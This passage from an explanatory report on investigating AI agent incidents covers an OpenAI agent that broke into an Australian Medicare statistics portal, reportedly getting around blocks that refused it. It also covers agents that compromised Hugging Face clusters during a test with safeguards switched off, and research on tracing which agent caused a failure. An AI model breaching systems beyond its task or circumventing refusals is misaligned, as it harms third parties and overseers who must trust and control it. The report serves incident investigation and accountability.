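Wijk and colleagues are much more cautious about their model-written analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. Its analysis contained errors that went unnoticed for some time, often failed to highlight the most important findings, and tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it was about. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to rely on much of the rest without checking it.

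GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators saw no case in which it lied in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. A second reading by another developer's model would have reduced this risk, as would requiring every finding to cite the exact transcript entries behind it.

### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face case at least had a victim that noticed the intrusion. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and the agency that runs it found out only when OpenAI told it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates from documents released in parliament:

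| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the flaw exists | 88 |

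OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, so the record existed for weeks before anyone looked for this kind of behaviour. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it spent the next 29 days validating and investigating the facts.

The other party's evidence can expire during such a delay. If the agency had kept its server logs for only 60 days, the entries from 19 June would have been gone by 18 August, three weeks before the email arrived. The agency would have had only OpenAI's account of what the agent read. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records and offered to supply supporting evidence.

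The portal's defences may have left useful traces. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that blocks had told the agent "no" and that it had found a way around them (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). A series of refused requests followed by a successful one can trigger an alarm, provided the server logs refusals. The government's inquiry set out to examine why its systems had missed the breach.

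### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers have studied a smaller version of the investigators' task, in which a model is given the log of a failed run by several cooperating agents and must name the agent and the step that caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When benchmark from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. They looked for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

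The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Later in 2025, West, Weng and colleagues, in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, used a model to assess whether correcting each suspect step would have prevented the failure. This raised step-level accuracy to 47.5% on logs from automatically generated teams and 29.3% on logs from hand-built teams.

Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records gave far better results on planted faults, which suggests that better records can help more than a better reader.

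The Hugging Face incident doesn't have one decisive error. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The package server had unknown flaws. On-call staff let the June run continue. At Hugging Face, a configuration mistake gave one shared account administrator rights over several clusters. Correcting any one of these problems might have prevented the intrusion or made it much smaller. Under the benchmark's definition, the decisive error would be the earliest one, which need not be the most serious or the easiest to fix.

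Rerunning the test under different conditions gives better evidence of cause than reading the log. OpenAI did this after the incident and found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the harness and standing instructions it uses in its products. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and outsiders can't repeat them without access to the internal model.

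### When the log is missing

If the log is lost, the text the agents wrote may still contain clues. Nian and colleagues studied a method called *implicit execution tracing*, which hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. Each agent has its own secret key, which makes some words slightly more likely than others. Someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a finished text.

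The method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. In a 200-token email written by several agents, between 27 and 36 tokens would be attributed to the wrong agent. That is accurate enough to identify who wrote most of a paragraph, but relying on it is risky if the dispute is about a single price.

Naming the agent behind a failure is harder. When the researchers removed all identifiers, agent-level attribution was right in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases. In a team of four, a random guess would be right 25% of the time. Token scores measure something different, so a high score doesn't mean an investigator can find the agent at fault.

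A company also has to set up the signal before the agents write anything, and someone has to keep the keys. The signal covers only text, so it can't recover a database query that left no trace in the final answer. It's a useful backup, but it doesn't justify keeping fewer logs.

### Technical cause and responsibility

By 16 July, Hugging Face had traced the intrusion from a malicious data set to its internal clusters, but didn't know which model had carried it out or who was running that model. Four days later, the shared credentials showed that the agents were OpenAI's, though they didn't establish who was to blame.

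A complete log of commands can establish all the technical steps of an incident without showing how to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved. In this case, OpenAI designed the test, switched off safeguards and included some tasks that were probably impossible. Its staff saw a warning and let the run continue. Hugging Face had given an account too many permissions. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but an agent can't pay compensation or stand trial.

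A legal case may also depend on facts that an agent's log doesn't contain. Schneier asked why US authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law mainly concerns intentional access, and a list of the agents' commands can't show what OpenAI's staff intended.

The Australian government's review produced a clear account of the Medicare breach, but the agent had broken no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government accepted the review's recommendations, including mandatory reporting of such incidents within a set time, and is considering making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent them.

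An offence of that kind would make the company's own decisions the central evidence. Investigators would need to know who approved the test, what the on-call staff saw on 27 June, why they let the run continue and who had the authority to stop it. OpenAI's report gives the staff's advice but not their reasons. In the Medicare case, investigators would ask what OpenAI knew on 12 August and who decided when to send the email. They could answer such questions reliably only with a record of people's decisions.
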